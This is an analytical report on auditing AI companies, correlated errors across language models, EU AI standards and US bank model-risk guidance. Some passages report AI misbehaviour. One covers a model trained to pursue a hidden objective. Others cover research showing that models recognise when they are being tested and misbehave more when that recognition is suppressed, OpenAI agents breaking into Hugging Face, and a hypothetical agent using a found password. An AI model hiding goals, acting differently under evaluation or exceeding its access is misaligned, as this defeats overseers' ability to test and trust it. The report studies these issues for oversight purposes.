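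In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. For one pollutant, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit, but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. For a random group of factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had someone else repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

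Because these changes were made together, the experiment can't show which mattered most. In both countries the auditors also examined something physical that a second person could measure again, so it was possible to catch a dishonest auditor as well as a dishonest factory.

### Outside auditors for the largest AI companies

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed an AI safety accord with President Trump at the White House. They promised to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, to bring in outside assessors, and to have an independent board committee review progress. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers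 reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no means of enforcement.

On 3 December the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on the accord's first dates. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a first review by the board committee. These pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

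The companies are due to hire their auditors a month before the internal standards have to exist. Auditors could use that month to push for standards they can test, but they could also end up agreeing a fee and a scope before anyone has defined the work.

**Who chooses and pays the auditor?** The companies hire the auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't say who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then be paid to approve them. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits, and would probably gain from rules that favour accredited firms. Another auditor's commentary, *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), also calls for rules, partly to protect careful auditors from cheaper competitors.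 Both have a commercial interest, but the evidence from India supports their concern about independence. It also supports taking the choice of auditor away from the company, which neither emphasises.

New York's law at least defines independence. An auditor may not work for the employer or the software vendor, have helped to develop or use the tool, or have a material financial interest in either company. But the employer can still choose and pay the auditor, and the city keeps no list of approved auditors. A central fund to pay auditors would be harder to run for frontier AI than for factories, because few organizations have the necessary skills and many of their staff have worked for the companies they would audit.

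**What access do auditors need?** In New York, the employer hires the auditor, but a vendor usually holds the software and its training data. The law places no duty on the vendor, and Wright and colleagues point out that auditors typically can't access the software or the data. Without them, an auditor can calculate impact ratios but can't determine why a ratio is low.

The same problem is more serious with frontier models. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's parameters and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, failed. This was a single exercise in which the teams knew that something might be wrong, and it doesn't show how much the parameters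 and the data each helped. It still suggests that an auditor with only a customer's access could miss a serious fault.

Auditors need some information that isn't in the model. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months earlier. An auditor might have learned of those concerns by interviewing staff in private, but not by only testing models. Giving auditors access can also create a security risk, because any outsider who can copy a model's parameters might leak them. A company can reduce this risk by having auditors work on its premises and computers.

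Auditors have some criteria to start from. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, sets requirements for how an organization manages AI. Certification covers the management system, not any particular model, as Power would have expected. Desai describes a newer offering from the American accountants' institute AICPA and the certification company AIUC. It combines an examination of a firm's security controls with technical tests of its AI agents, which auditors repeat every quarter.

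The White House statement offers a partial criterion. It says the controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Someone still has to decide what counts as unexpected. Suppose an agent that is fixing a program finds a colleague's password and uses it. An auditor could check that the company has a written policy on passwords and a log of who approved it. Or the auditor could leave passwords where agents can find them in a thousand test runs and count how often the agents use them. The second check tests the agents' behavior more directly, but a company would have to accept in advance that the result might be embarrassing.

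## Do common standards make AI systems more fragile?

If auditors ran the same password test at all six companies in the White House accord, anyone could compare the results. But if the test missed a fault, all six companies could have that fault and pass. Farmers take a similar risk when they all plant one variety of a crop. In a monoculture, many users rely on one variety, model or method, so one flaw affects them all. Standards can create monocultures, though in AI other causes have mattered more so far.

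### Ten banks and one applicant

Suppose ten banks each use their own model, each model wrongly refuses 5 percent of good applicants, and the models' mistakes are unrelated. The chance that all ten refuse the same good applicant is

0.05¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 10 trillion.

If the banks share one model, the chance is 5 percent. In both cases, someone who applies to all ten banks can expect 0.5 wrongful refusals on average (10 × 0.05).

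Sharing a model also reduces the proportion of good applicants who are wrongly refused at least once, from 40 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁰) to 5 percent. Borrowers are still better off with separate models, because they need only one bank to approve a loan. But if a single failure anywhere would be a disaster, a shared system might be preferable, because failures would happen on fewer occasions.

Real models fall between these extremes, and a small overlap in their errors removes most of the protection. Suppose 1 percent of good applicants have finances so unusual that every model refuses them, and the models make unrelated mistakes about everyone else. Each model can still have an error rate of 5 percent, but all ten banks refuse one good applicant in 100. That is about 100 billion times the rate if all their mistakes were unrelated.

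### The corn blight of 1970

Companies that produce hybrid corn seed have to stop the mother plants from pollinating themselves. Workers used to do this by pulling off the tassels, which carry the pollen. In the 1960s American seed companies avoided this labour by breeding from plants with Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, which prevents them from making fertile pollen. Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus, and a corn plant inherits it from its mother. Hybrids with quite different genes in the nucleus could therefore share the same cytoplasm, and by 1970 an estimated 85 to 90 percent of US corn had the Texas type.

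The trait also made plants vulnerable to a new form of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight. Breeders hadn't known this, Don Duvick of the seed company Pioneer recalled in MPR's *Crop seeds, part 1* (1984), but there had been some warning. *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017) dates the discovery of the mutation to 1961, in the Philippines, and its arrival in the Corn Belt to 1969. Researchers in Wisconsin had also noticed the weakness while studying another disease. When they planted lines that were genetically identical except for the cytoplasm, only those with the Texas type were susceptible, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn* (2025).

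*Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024) estimates that the epidemic destroyed about 16 percent of the 1970 corn crop, a loss of about $8 billion in today's money. The share of the crop lost was much smaller than the share of plants that were vulnerable because the disease did not strike everywhere. *Mapping the 1970 corn blight* (2012) shows that county yields were far below normal in the southeast but normal or good in the north and west of the Corn Belt.

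The epidemic lasted only one year. Seed companies went back to plants that workers had to detassel by hand, and North Dakota State University's *Maternal Inheritance and Maternal Effects* notes that the resulting hybrids performed somewhat less well. The switch could happen quickly because lines with other cytoplasm still existed and farmers could plant them with their existing machinery, whereas a spruce plantation takes decades to replace.

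Companies chose the Texas trait because it was cheaper, and no regulator had asked for uniform corn. The blight is therefore good evidence about monoculture but weak evidence about legibility mandates.

### Banks that sell at the same time

In banking, regulators did have a part in making firms act alike. In 1996 the Basel Committee, which sets standards for international banks, let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed against trading losses. The models had to report value at risk, the loss that a bank should exceed in only 1 percent of periods of a given length. In a simple case,

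value at risk = 2.33 × volatility × size of holding,

where volatility measures how much the price typically moves. A bank with enough capital for a value at risk of €23.3 million can hold €1 billion of bonds if volatility is 1 percent. If volatility rises to 1.25 percent, the bank has to cut its holding to €800 million or find more capital. When ten such banks respond by selling, they put €2 billion of bonds on the market together. The price falls, volatility rises again, and the formula may tell them all to sell more.

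Jon Danielsson and colleagues at the London School of Economics warned in 2001 that rules of this kind could make crashes worse. After the 2008 financial crisis, the legal scholars Citron and Pasquale compared the "converging methods of credit assessment" to a farm monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote them in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). It is hard to know how much shared methods contributed to the crisis, because banks had also borrowed heavily and bought similar mortgage investments, and they would have lost a lot of money with any model.

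When the Basel Committee asked banks in 2013 to assess the same test portfolios, their models gave widely different answers. Banks with different models can still sell at the same time if they apply the same kind of limit to the same market prices. The committee wanted banks to be comparable, so it treated the variation mainly as a problem and later restricted how far a bank's own model could lower its capital requirement. Some of the variation may have been useful, but a supervisor can't easily distinguish an independent judgement from an attempt to hold less capital.

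### A more accurate algorithm that leaves both firms worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a shared algorithm can do harm even without a shock such as a blight or a crash. In their model, two firms each hire one person. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest remaining candidate on its list. A firm can have its own recruiters rank the candidates or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same list.

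To see how this can go wrong, suppose three candidates are worth 10, 2 and 0 to either firm. Recruiters rank them correctly 70 percent of the time and in reverse order the other 30 percent. The algorithm ranks them correctly 80 percent of the time and in reverse order the other 20 percent. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

| This firm uses | Other firm uses recruiters | Other firm uses the algorithm |
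|---|---|---|
| Its own recruiters | 5.13 | 4.82 |
| The algorithm | 5.82 | 5.00 |

Each firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore adopt it and get 5.00 each, although they would have got 5.13 each if both had kept their recruiters. The firm that chooses second always gets the middle candidate when the two share a list, but with separate lists it sometimes gets the best candidate because the first firm mistakenly passed them over.

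The theorem requires two conditions:

- When two equally accurate lists disagree about who is best, the first name on either list is still better, on average, than the second name on that list. In the example the averages are 5 and 2.
- The firm that chooses second does better if the firm before it used a less accurate list.

If both hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though it leaves them worse off together. Sharing a more accurate algorithm can also help them. If the one in the example were right 90 percent of the time, each firm would get 5.50, which would be an improvement.

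The model is also very small, with two firms, one vacancy each and candidates who accept any offer. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how much self-interested choices can reduce total value in a related hiring market, and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. The theorem is better treated as a reason to check whether a shared tool improves results for a whole market than as a prediction that it won't.

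### How often do language models make the same mistake?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer. It looks only at questions that both models got wrong, because two good models will agree on most questions by both being right. In one set of results, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. Pairs of models chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. In another set, with 349 models and usually more options, they matched 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent by chance.

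Models from the same company or with the same underlying design had more errors in common. More accurate models also made more of the same errors, even when they came from different companies, so the overlap may grow as models improve.

Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so comparing models with random guessing can overstate how related their errors are. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) accounted for this by estimating how tempting each question's wrong answers were from the responses of the other models in the study. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, it still found more shared errors than chance would explain.

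Tieman and Markou also tried to predict which pairs of models would fail together. They used a file-compression program to compare the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts. Texts that have patterns in common shrink more when the program compresses them together. After correcting for how often each character appeared, they sorted the pairs by this measure of similarity. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared errors fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the least similar. Sorting the pairs by the meaning of their answers made almost no difference. They did not test whether a group of dissimilar models makes better decisions.

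A vote among models may therefore be less reliable than it looks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 percent. The vote fell short partly because it gave weak models the same weight as strong ones.

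Some errors that models share may be mistakes in the questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions and found six that all four got wrong. It lists flawed questions as a possible reason, along with misconceptions that the models picked up from similar training data.

Kim and colleagues also simulated the effect on job applicants. Twenty firms used the same job description, and each interviewed the top quarter of its ranking. If the rankings were unrelated, 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview anywhere (0.75²⁰). If all the firms used one model, 75 percent would get none. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, the figure was around 20 percent. Some of those exclusions are justified, because twenty excellent recruiters would also agree that some people don't suit the job. But the simulation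 shows that buying from different suppliers provides much less independence than it appears to.

### Did regulation make the models alike?

Kim and colleagues published their results in June 2025, more than a year before any harmonised standard for the EU AI Act took effect, so those standards could not have caused what they found. A more likely cause is that developers train on much the same internet text, use similar methods, and sometimes train one model on another's output. Two banks may also buy from different vendors that both rent the same language model. The banks would then share a weakness, like farmers who planted different hybrids with the same cytoplasm.

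Standards could still make AI systems more similar, and how much depends on what they standardize. A common format for documentation has almost no effect on which applicants a model refuses. A common test has more effect, because developers will tune their models to pass it. If the test catches 90 percent of serious faults, the remaining 10 percent can go undetected at every company, whereas companies using different tests would probably miss different faults.

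The greatest risk comes from a rule that prescribes the exact method. A law that requires lenders to use a scorecard still lets them choose the variables, and Rudin's argument that different models can fit the same data equally well suggests that many different scorecards could work. If the law also specified eight questions and the points for each, every lender would refuse the same people.

### What the EU has standardized so far

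EU product laws set out general duties and leave the technical details to harmonised standards. The European Commission explained the process in a reply to the European Ombudsman. The Commission requests a standard, and private standards organisations, in this case CEN and CENELEC, draft it. If the Commission approves the draft, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", so authorities treat it as complying with the duties that the standard covers. Companies may comply in other ways, but they have to make their own case that they meet those duties, which gives them a strong incentive to follow the standard.

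CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI in 2021, and the Commission first requested standards in 2023. Work was slow, and CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports that the two organisations adopted an exceptional package of measures to speed it up. The first harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286, has applied since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Luxembourg's standards site, Portail Qualité, lists others still in development, including one on risk management.

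EN 18286 covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for companies' governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. Two companies could follow it closely and still build completely different models, so it is unlikely to create a monoculture by itself. The standards still to come could influence design more.

Slow drafting makes any mistake in a standard last longer. EU standards take six years on average. *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the Commission proposed in October 2026 to cut this to four. Even a four-year process would suit documentation standards better than tests of what AI agents can do, because such tests could be out of date within months.

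It is also hard to find out who writes the standards. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the AI committee and that the public can't see who its experts work for. The European Commission had told the group that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. The Commission's observers attend the committee's meetings but don't help draft the standards. The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the record published with the European Commission's reply (2026). Two days later, she still asked the Commission for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

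### Do compliance costs favour large firms?

A legibility mandate could also produce a monoculture indirectly, by driving small suppliers out of the market. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a Commission estimate that compliance adds between €23,850 and €40,400 to the cost of certain high-risk systems. If a vendor spends €40,000 on compliance for a credit model, that comes to €40 per bank if it has 1,000 customers, but €4,000 per bank if it has ten.

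Nobody can yet measure whether the AI Act has this effect, because the high-risk duties don't start until December 2027. The nearest evidence comes from privacy law. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used about 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers for EU visitors shortly after the GDPR took effect in 2018. The suppliers' market became about 17 percent more concentrated, and Google and Facebook gained share. Websites may have chosen well-known suppliers because they worried about fines, rather than because of compliance costs. The comparison with the AI Act is also imperfect, because a website can drop an advertising tool much more easily than a bank can drop a credit model.

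A standard can also lower costs. A small vendor that follows a published procedure needs less legal help than one that has to interpret the law itself. The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act* calls for standards that support a level playing field, particularly for small and medium-sized developers. Whether the standards do so will depend partly on who has time to sit on the committee that writes them.

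### Replacement, repair and measurement

The corn harvest recovered quickly because farmers could switch to different seed without changing anything else. AI standards could also make switching easier, by fixing the format of a model's inputs and outputs. A bank that discovers a fault in its model could then replace it with another supplier's in weeks, without first rebuilding the systems around it. Such a standard also makes it easier for banks to use different models, since no bank is tied to one supplier.

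Sharing a model also makes faults easier to find, provided the banks using it report errors in a common form to someone who reads the reports. Suppose a fault affects one application in 10,000, and each bank handles 1,000 applications a month. A single bank will see the fault about once every ten months. Ten banks using the same model will together see it about once a month, and one correction will then fix it for all ten.

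The benefit of a quick correction depends on how fast users can install it. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals. The company withdrew the update within 90 minutes, but affected organizations had to repair many of the machines by hand, and some took days to recover.

Common tests also let researchers discover that language models share errors. Kim and colleagues could compare hundreds of models only because the models had answered the same questions. A bank supervisor could similarly take the applications of 10,000 past borrowers who repaid their loans, run them through ten banks' models, and count how many people all ten would refuse. If the models' mistakes were unrelated and each model refused 5 percent of the borrowers, the supervisor would expect to find nobody. Finding 100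 people would show that the models share a serious flaw. The count would leave out anyone whom every bank had always refused, because there is no record of whether they would have repaid.

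## Is it better to regulate results than inner workings?

A supervisor who runs ten banks' models on the same past borrowers can find a shared flaw without looking inside any of them. Some critics of legibility mandates would regulate AI this way in general. The regulator would set a standard for what a system does, test whether it meets the standard, and leave the inner workings to the builder. Governments already regulate medicines, houses and car exhausts at least partly by results, and the record is mixed.

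### Design, management and performance

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they apply. A design rule, which the paper calls technology-based, prescribes the equipment or method. A management rule makes the firm identify its own risks, plan how to control them and keep records. A performance rule sets the result and lets the firm decide how to reach it. A city could require restaurants to install a particular fridge (design), to work out where food might spoil and log the temperature there (management), or to keep bacteria in the food they serve below a limit (performance). For a bank's credit model, the equivalents would be a compulsory scorecard, a duty to validate and document the model, and a cap on the share of creditworthy applicants it refuses.

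Coglianese and Lazer think the choice depends mainly on whether the regulator can measure the result and on how much firms differ. If measurement is easy, a performance rule lets each firm find its cheapest solution. If measurement is hard but firms are similar, one prescribed design may suit them all. They recommend management rules where results are hard to measure and firms vary. AI fits that description fairly well, and the EU's first AI standard, on quality management, is such a rule. The drawback, as Power saw in audits, is that procedures are easier to check than safety.

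### Medicines that nobody could explain

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain. They have given lithium for bipolar disorder for decades and still aren't sure why it works. The philosopher Alex John London uses both drugs in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) to argue against demanding that medical AI explain itself. Medicine's knowledge of causes is often incomplete or wrong, so good evidence that a treatment works can matter more than an explanation of how it works. London wants regulators to ask whether an AI system has been carefully validated for a particular use. Insisting on a readable system that is less accurate may harm patients.

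A convincing mechanism can also mislead. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because irregular heartbeats often precede sudden death. The reasoning was easy to follow, but in a large trial of two of these drugs, 63 of the 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

Google, which sells AI services to banks, makes a similar case for finance. It wants extensive and continuing tests of outcomes to be "primary" when regulators judge whether a bank's machine-learning model is sound.

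The comparison with medicine is too favorable to AI in some ways. Besides judging a pill's results, drug regulators review its chemistry, require animal studies and inspect the factory, so they don't treat it as a black box. A pill also stays the same after approval, while a vendor can change an AI model every month. And many developers test medical AI only on old records, which provide much weaker evidence than the randomized trials in London's examples.

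### What a clean test record leaves open

Suppose a bank tests an AI agent on 3,000 payments and it makes no serious mistake. If the agent's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a clean record is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰,

which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3 ÷ 3,000, or 1 in 1,000. The bank can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, but no more than that. If the agent then makes a million payments a day, up to a thousand serious mistakes a day would be consistent with its perfect score. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the bank would need about three million clean tests.

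This calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble the cases the system will handle in use. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used American model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. According to its developer, the model rated a random patient with sepsis as riskier than a random patient without it 76 to 83 percent of the time. In Michigan the figure was 63 percent, and the model missed about two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Different definitions of sepsis may explain part of the gap. The researchers found the problem by independently testing the model's results, so their study supports better testing at least as much as it supports examining a model's inner workings.

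### Houses that rotted

In the early 1990s New Zealand replaced much of its detailed building regulation with a performance code. Outside walls had to keep out damaging moisture, and the structure had to last at least fifty years, but builders could choose how to meet these requirements. Many built houses with smooth, plaster-like cladding, narrow eaves and no gap behind the cladding for water to drain. Later in the decade a change in the timber standard also let them use untreated wood for the frames. Water got in and couldn't get out, and the frames rotted. A 2009 estimate for the government put the number of affected homes at about 42,000 and the cost at NZ$11.3 billion, though both figures were very uncertain.

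*Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, by the political scientist Peter May (2003), attributes the failure largely to a lack of accountability. A goal such as keeping out moisture gave inspectors nothing definite to measure, so they had to predict whether a newly finished house would stay dry for fifty years. Builders could also hire private certifiers instead of using the council's inspectors, which gave certifiers some reason to be lenient. Once installed, the cladding hid many of the joints that determined whether a wall would leak, so an inspector had to see them during construction or rely on the builder.

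### Cars that recognized the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars had to meet a precise emissions limit, and regulators had good instruments. But the laboratory test followed a fixed procedure that every manufacturer knew, and regulators seldom measured cars on the road. Volkswagen installed software that recognized the test and turned the emission controls fully on. In normal driving, the cars emitted far more pollution than the law allowed. Outside researchers found the discrepancy by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment, and the scandal became public in 2015.

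A less predictable test was enough to reveal the excess pollution without anyone reading the software, and the European Union has since added road tests. But investigators had to know about the software to establish that the cause was deliberate cheating and not a faulty part.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote their test detector on purpose, but a language model can learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) asked models whether transcripts came from a test or from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. Newer models are probably better at this.

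A model's ability to recognize a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves. In 2025, Anthropic researchers weakened internal signals associated with recognizing a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and some kinds of misbehaviour became somewhat more common. Testing only the model's outward behaviour had therefore made it look a little safer than it was. The researchers had to alter the model's inner workings to discover this, but they didn't need to understand all of them.

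### What US regulators asked of banks in 2011

American bank regulators tried for fifteen years to check both results and inner workings. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which bankers usually call SR 11-7. It covers the models that banks use to grant credit, value investments and calculate capital. The guidance is a management rule in Coglianese and Lazer's sense. Its 21 pages describe how a bank should manage its models, but don't forbid any type of model.

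The regulators' central idea was "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who have the incentive, competence and influence to get a model changed. A reviewer whose bonus depends on launching the model lacks the incentive. The regulators expected little of it from the model's own users, who rarely question a result that suits them.

For the loan model from the start of this report, validation under SR 11-7 would have had three parts:

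- Conceptual soundness. Reviewers ask why the developers chose these variables, whether the data resemble the bank's own applicants, and whether a small change in income makes the score jump.
- Ongoing monitoring. The bank checks that its inputs are still accurate, compares the model with alternatives and studies the cases in which staff overruled it.
- Outcomes analysis. The bank compares forecasts with what happened. If the model predicts that 200 of 10,000 borrowers will default within a year and 300 do, chance is a poor explanation. If defaults are independent, chance will seldom move the count by more than about 30.

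The Federal Reserve and OCC treated overrides as evidence about a bank's model. If loan officers often overrule the model and turn out to be right, the bank probably needs to revise it. Tanzania's planners had no comparable way to learn from farmers.

The regulators also had reasons not to rely on outcomes alone. Long-term forecasts take years to check, so they suggested early-warning measures in the meantime. They also warned that estimates of risk can become too optimistic in good times, and a model that has never been tested in a recession can have an excellent record.

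Much of SR 11-7 concerned legibility. Each bank was to keep an inventory of its models, review every model at least once a year, and document each one in enough detail for "parties unfamiliar with a model" to understand its operation, limits and main assumptions. SR 11-7 was formally only guidance, but according to Davis Polk's *Key changes under the federal banking agencies' revised model risk management guidance* (2026), examiners long treated it as if it had the force of law.

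### What the 2026 text dropped

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter text, SR 26-2. The table compares the two using the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) and a comparison by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

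| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to make estimates | Only "complex" methods; simple arithmetic and fixed rules without such theory don't count |
| Which banks | All sizes, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
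| Documentation | Enough for a stranger to understand the model | "Adequate" |
| Models from vendors | Evidence from the vendor on design and testing, plus a fallback plan | An understanding of the model and continued monitoring; no explicit fallback plan |
| Board of directors | Approves the policies every year, itself or through delegates | Clear roles and accountability |
| Ignoring the guidance | No stated consequence | No supervisory criticism for that alone |

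The documentation change reduces legibility most directly, because banks no longer have a written standard for how much someone unfamiliar with a model should be able to understand. The regulators have also relaxed what they mean by conceptual soundness. In 2011 they expected banks to justify a model's theory and design, but they now accept that for some models it "may be more practical" to use interpretability measures or comparisons with other models. A bank can therefore defend a black-box credit model partly by its performance, which is close to what London recommends for medicine.

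Effective challenge remains, as do the comparison of forecasts with outcomes and the warning about models that rely on the same data or assumptions. The regulators can still act against unsafe or unsound practices that result from managing models badly, but an examiner has to show that a bank's neglect of its models is dangerous, and can't simply point to a missed annual review.

The agencies attribute the revision to supervisory experience, feedback from banks and advances in modelling. The OCC also wanted to reduce "unnecessary burden" (quoted in Davis Polk). In a May 2026 speech published by the Federal Reserve (2026), Michelle Bowman, who leads the Fed's work on bank supervision, said that supervisors had expanded the scope of the old guidance over time. Its definition of a model was so broad that it included many ordinary spreadsheets. A narrower scope could save money and also improve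 oversight, because reviewers would spend less time on harmless spreadsheets and have more for credit models. That depends on banks using the time for their riskier models, which the new guidance encourages but can't enforce.

The OCC also withdrew some older material, including a 1997 bulletin on how to examine credit scoring models (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

### Was it prudent to leave out the newest AI?

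A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other machine learning. The old guidance, SR 11-7, would have suited the excluded systems poorly. It was written for models that turn data into quantitative estimates, and a language model that drafts letters to customers makes no forecast that a bank could compare with an outcome. The vendor may also replace the model several times between annual reviews, and may refuse to disclose details of its design. Even *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an American Banker opinion article that criticizes the exclusion, accepts that rigidly applying SR 11-7 to language models was slowing careful use of them.

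The history of SR 11-7 is another argument for waiting. Regulators wrote it for the statistical models of 2011, examiners came to treat it almost as law, and it stayed in force for fifteen years. Guidance on AI agents written in a hurry might have lasted as long.

The Federal Reserve and the other agencies still expect a bank to use its general risk management to determine the controls for any tool outside the guidance. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks must address the risks of generative AI even if the technology changes too quickly for definitive guidance. A lender that denies someone credit on a language model's recommendation must still give accurate reasons under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

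The critics reply that regulators removed a framework without replacing it. American Banker says SR 11-7 was a response to the 2008 crisis. Before the crisis, banks had trusted models that underestimated how losses would coincide, and those models had faced too little independent challenge. American Banker adds that agents often work in chains, where one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input. Suppose one agent reads a loan applicant's payslips, another estimates what she can afford and a third sets her credit limit. If each is 98 percent accurate in its own test, their errors are independent and any error spoils the result, the chain is right about 94 percent of the time (0.98³). It is also possible that nobody has tested the whole chain or is responsible for it.

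That argument is sound, but some of the article's evidence is weak. It cites a finding from Galileo AI, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI, that a single compromised agent corrupted 87 percent of later decisions within four hours. The article also uses an opinion by Congress's audit office, the GAO, to suggest that guidance of this kind carries full supervisory force. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Supervision and Regulation Letter 11-7* (2019) concluded more narrowly that SR 11-7 was a rule under an act that lets Congress review and overturn agency rules.

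Another objection is that the footnote sorts systems by technology instead of by what they can do. A formula that adds up a few facts about an applicant may fall within the guidance, while an agent that reads the same application and approves the loan falls outside it. This gives a bank a reason to prefer the less readable system, though probably a small one, because the bank wouldn't face criticism merely for departing from the guidance.

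### How the gap began to close

By June 2026, examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations without waiting for new guidance, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026). *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that regulators had stepped up these efforts by October. In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79 percent of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for AI examinations (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026).

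Some politicians want more oversight. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general asked Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* (Law360) reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee objects to separate policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks at all. If she is right about their effect, better guidance on AI wouldn't help much by itself, because an examiner could understand a problem and still be unable to press the bank to fix it.

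On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI, which it now calls "super intelligence" to match the administration's usage. The OCC (2026) bases the strength of controls on the consequences of failure, and notes that a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. This corrects the main oddity in the April footnote. A bank may, for example, record an agent's purpose, which data and systems it can reach, what it may do and when a person has to step in.

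The word "may" is important because the framework guides examiners and creates no new expectations for banks, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes. The OCC also issued it without the Fed or the FDIC. Still, the framework weakens the case for having said so little in April. Questions such as what an agent is allowed to do and who can stop it don't depend on this year's technology, and regulators could have asked them without prescribing how to validate a language model. Regulators were prudent to leave generative AI out of the old validation rules, but it was harder to justify offering nothing specific in their place for more than six months.

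### Which faults can testing reach?

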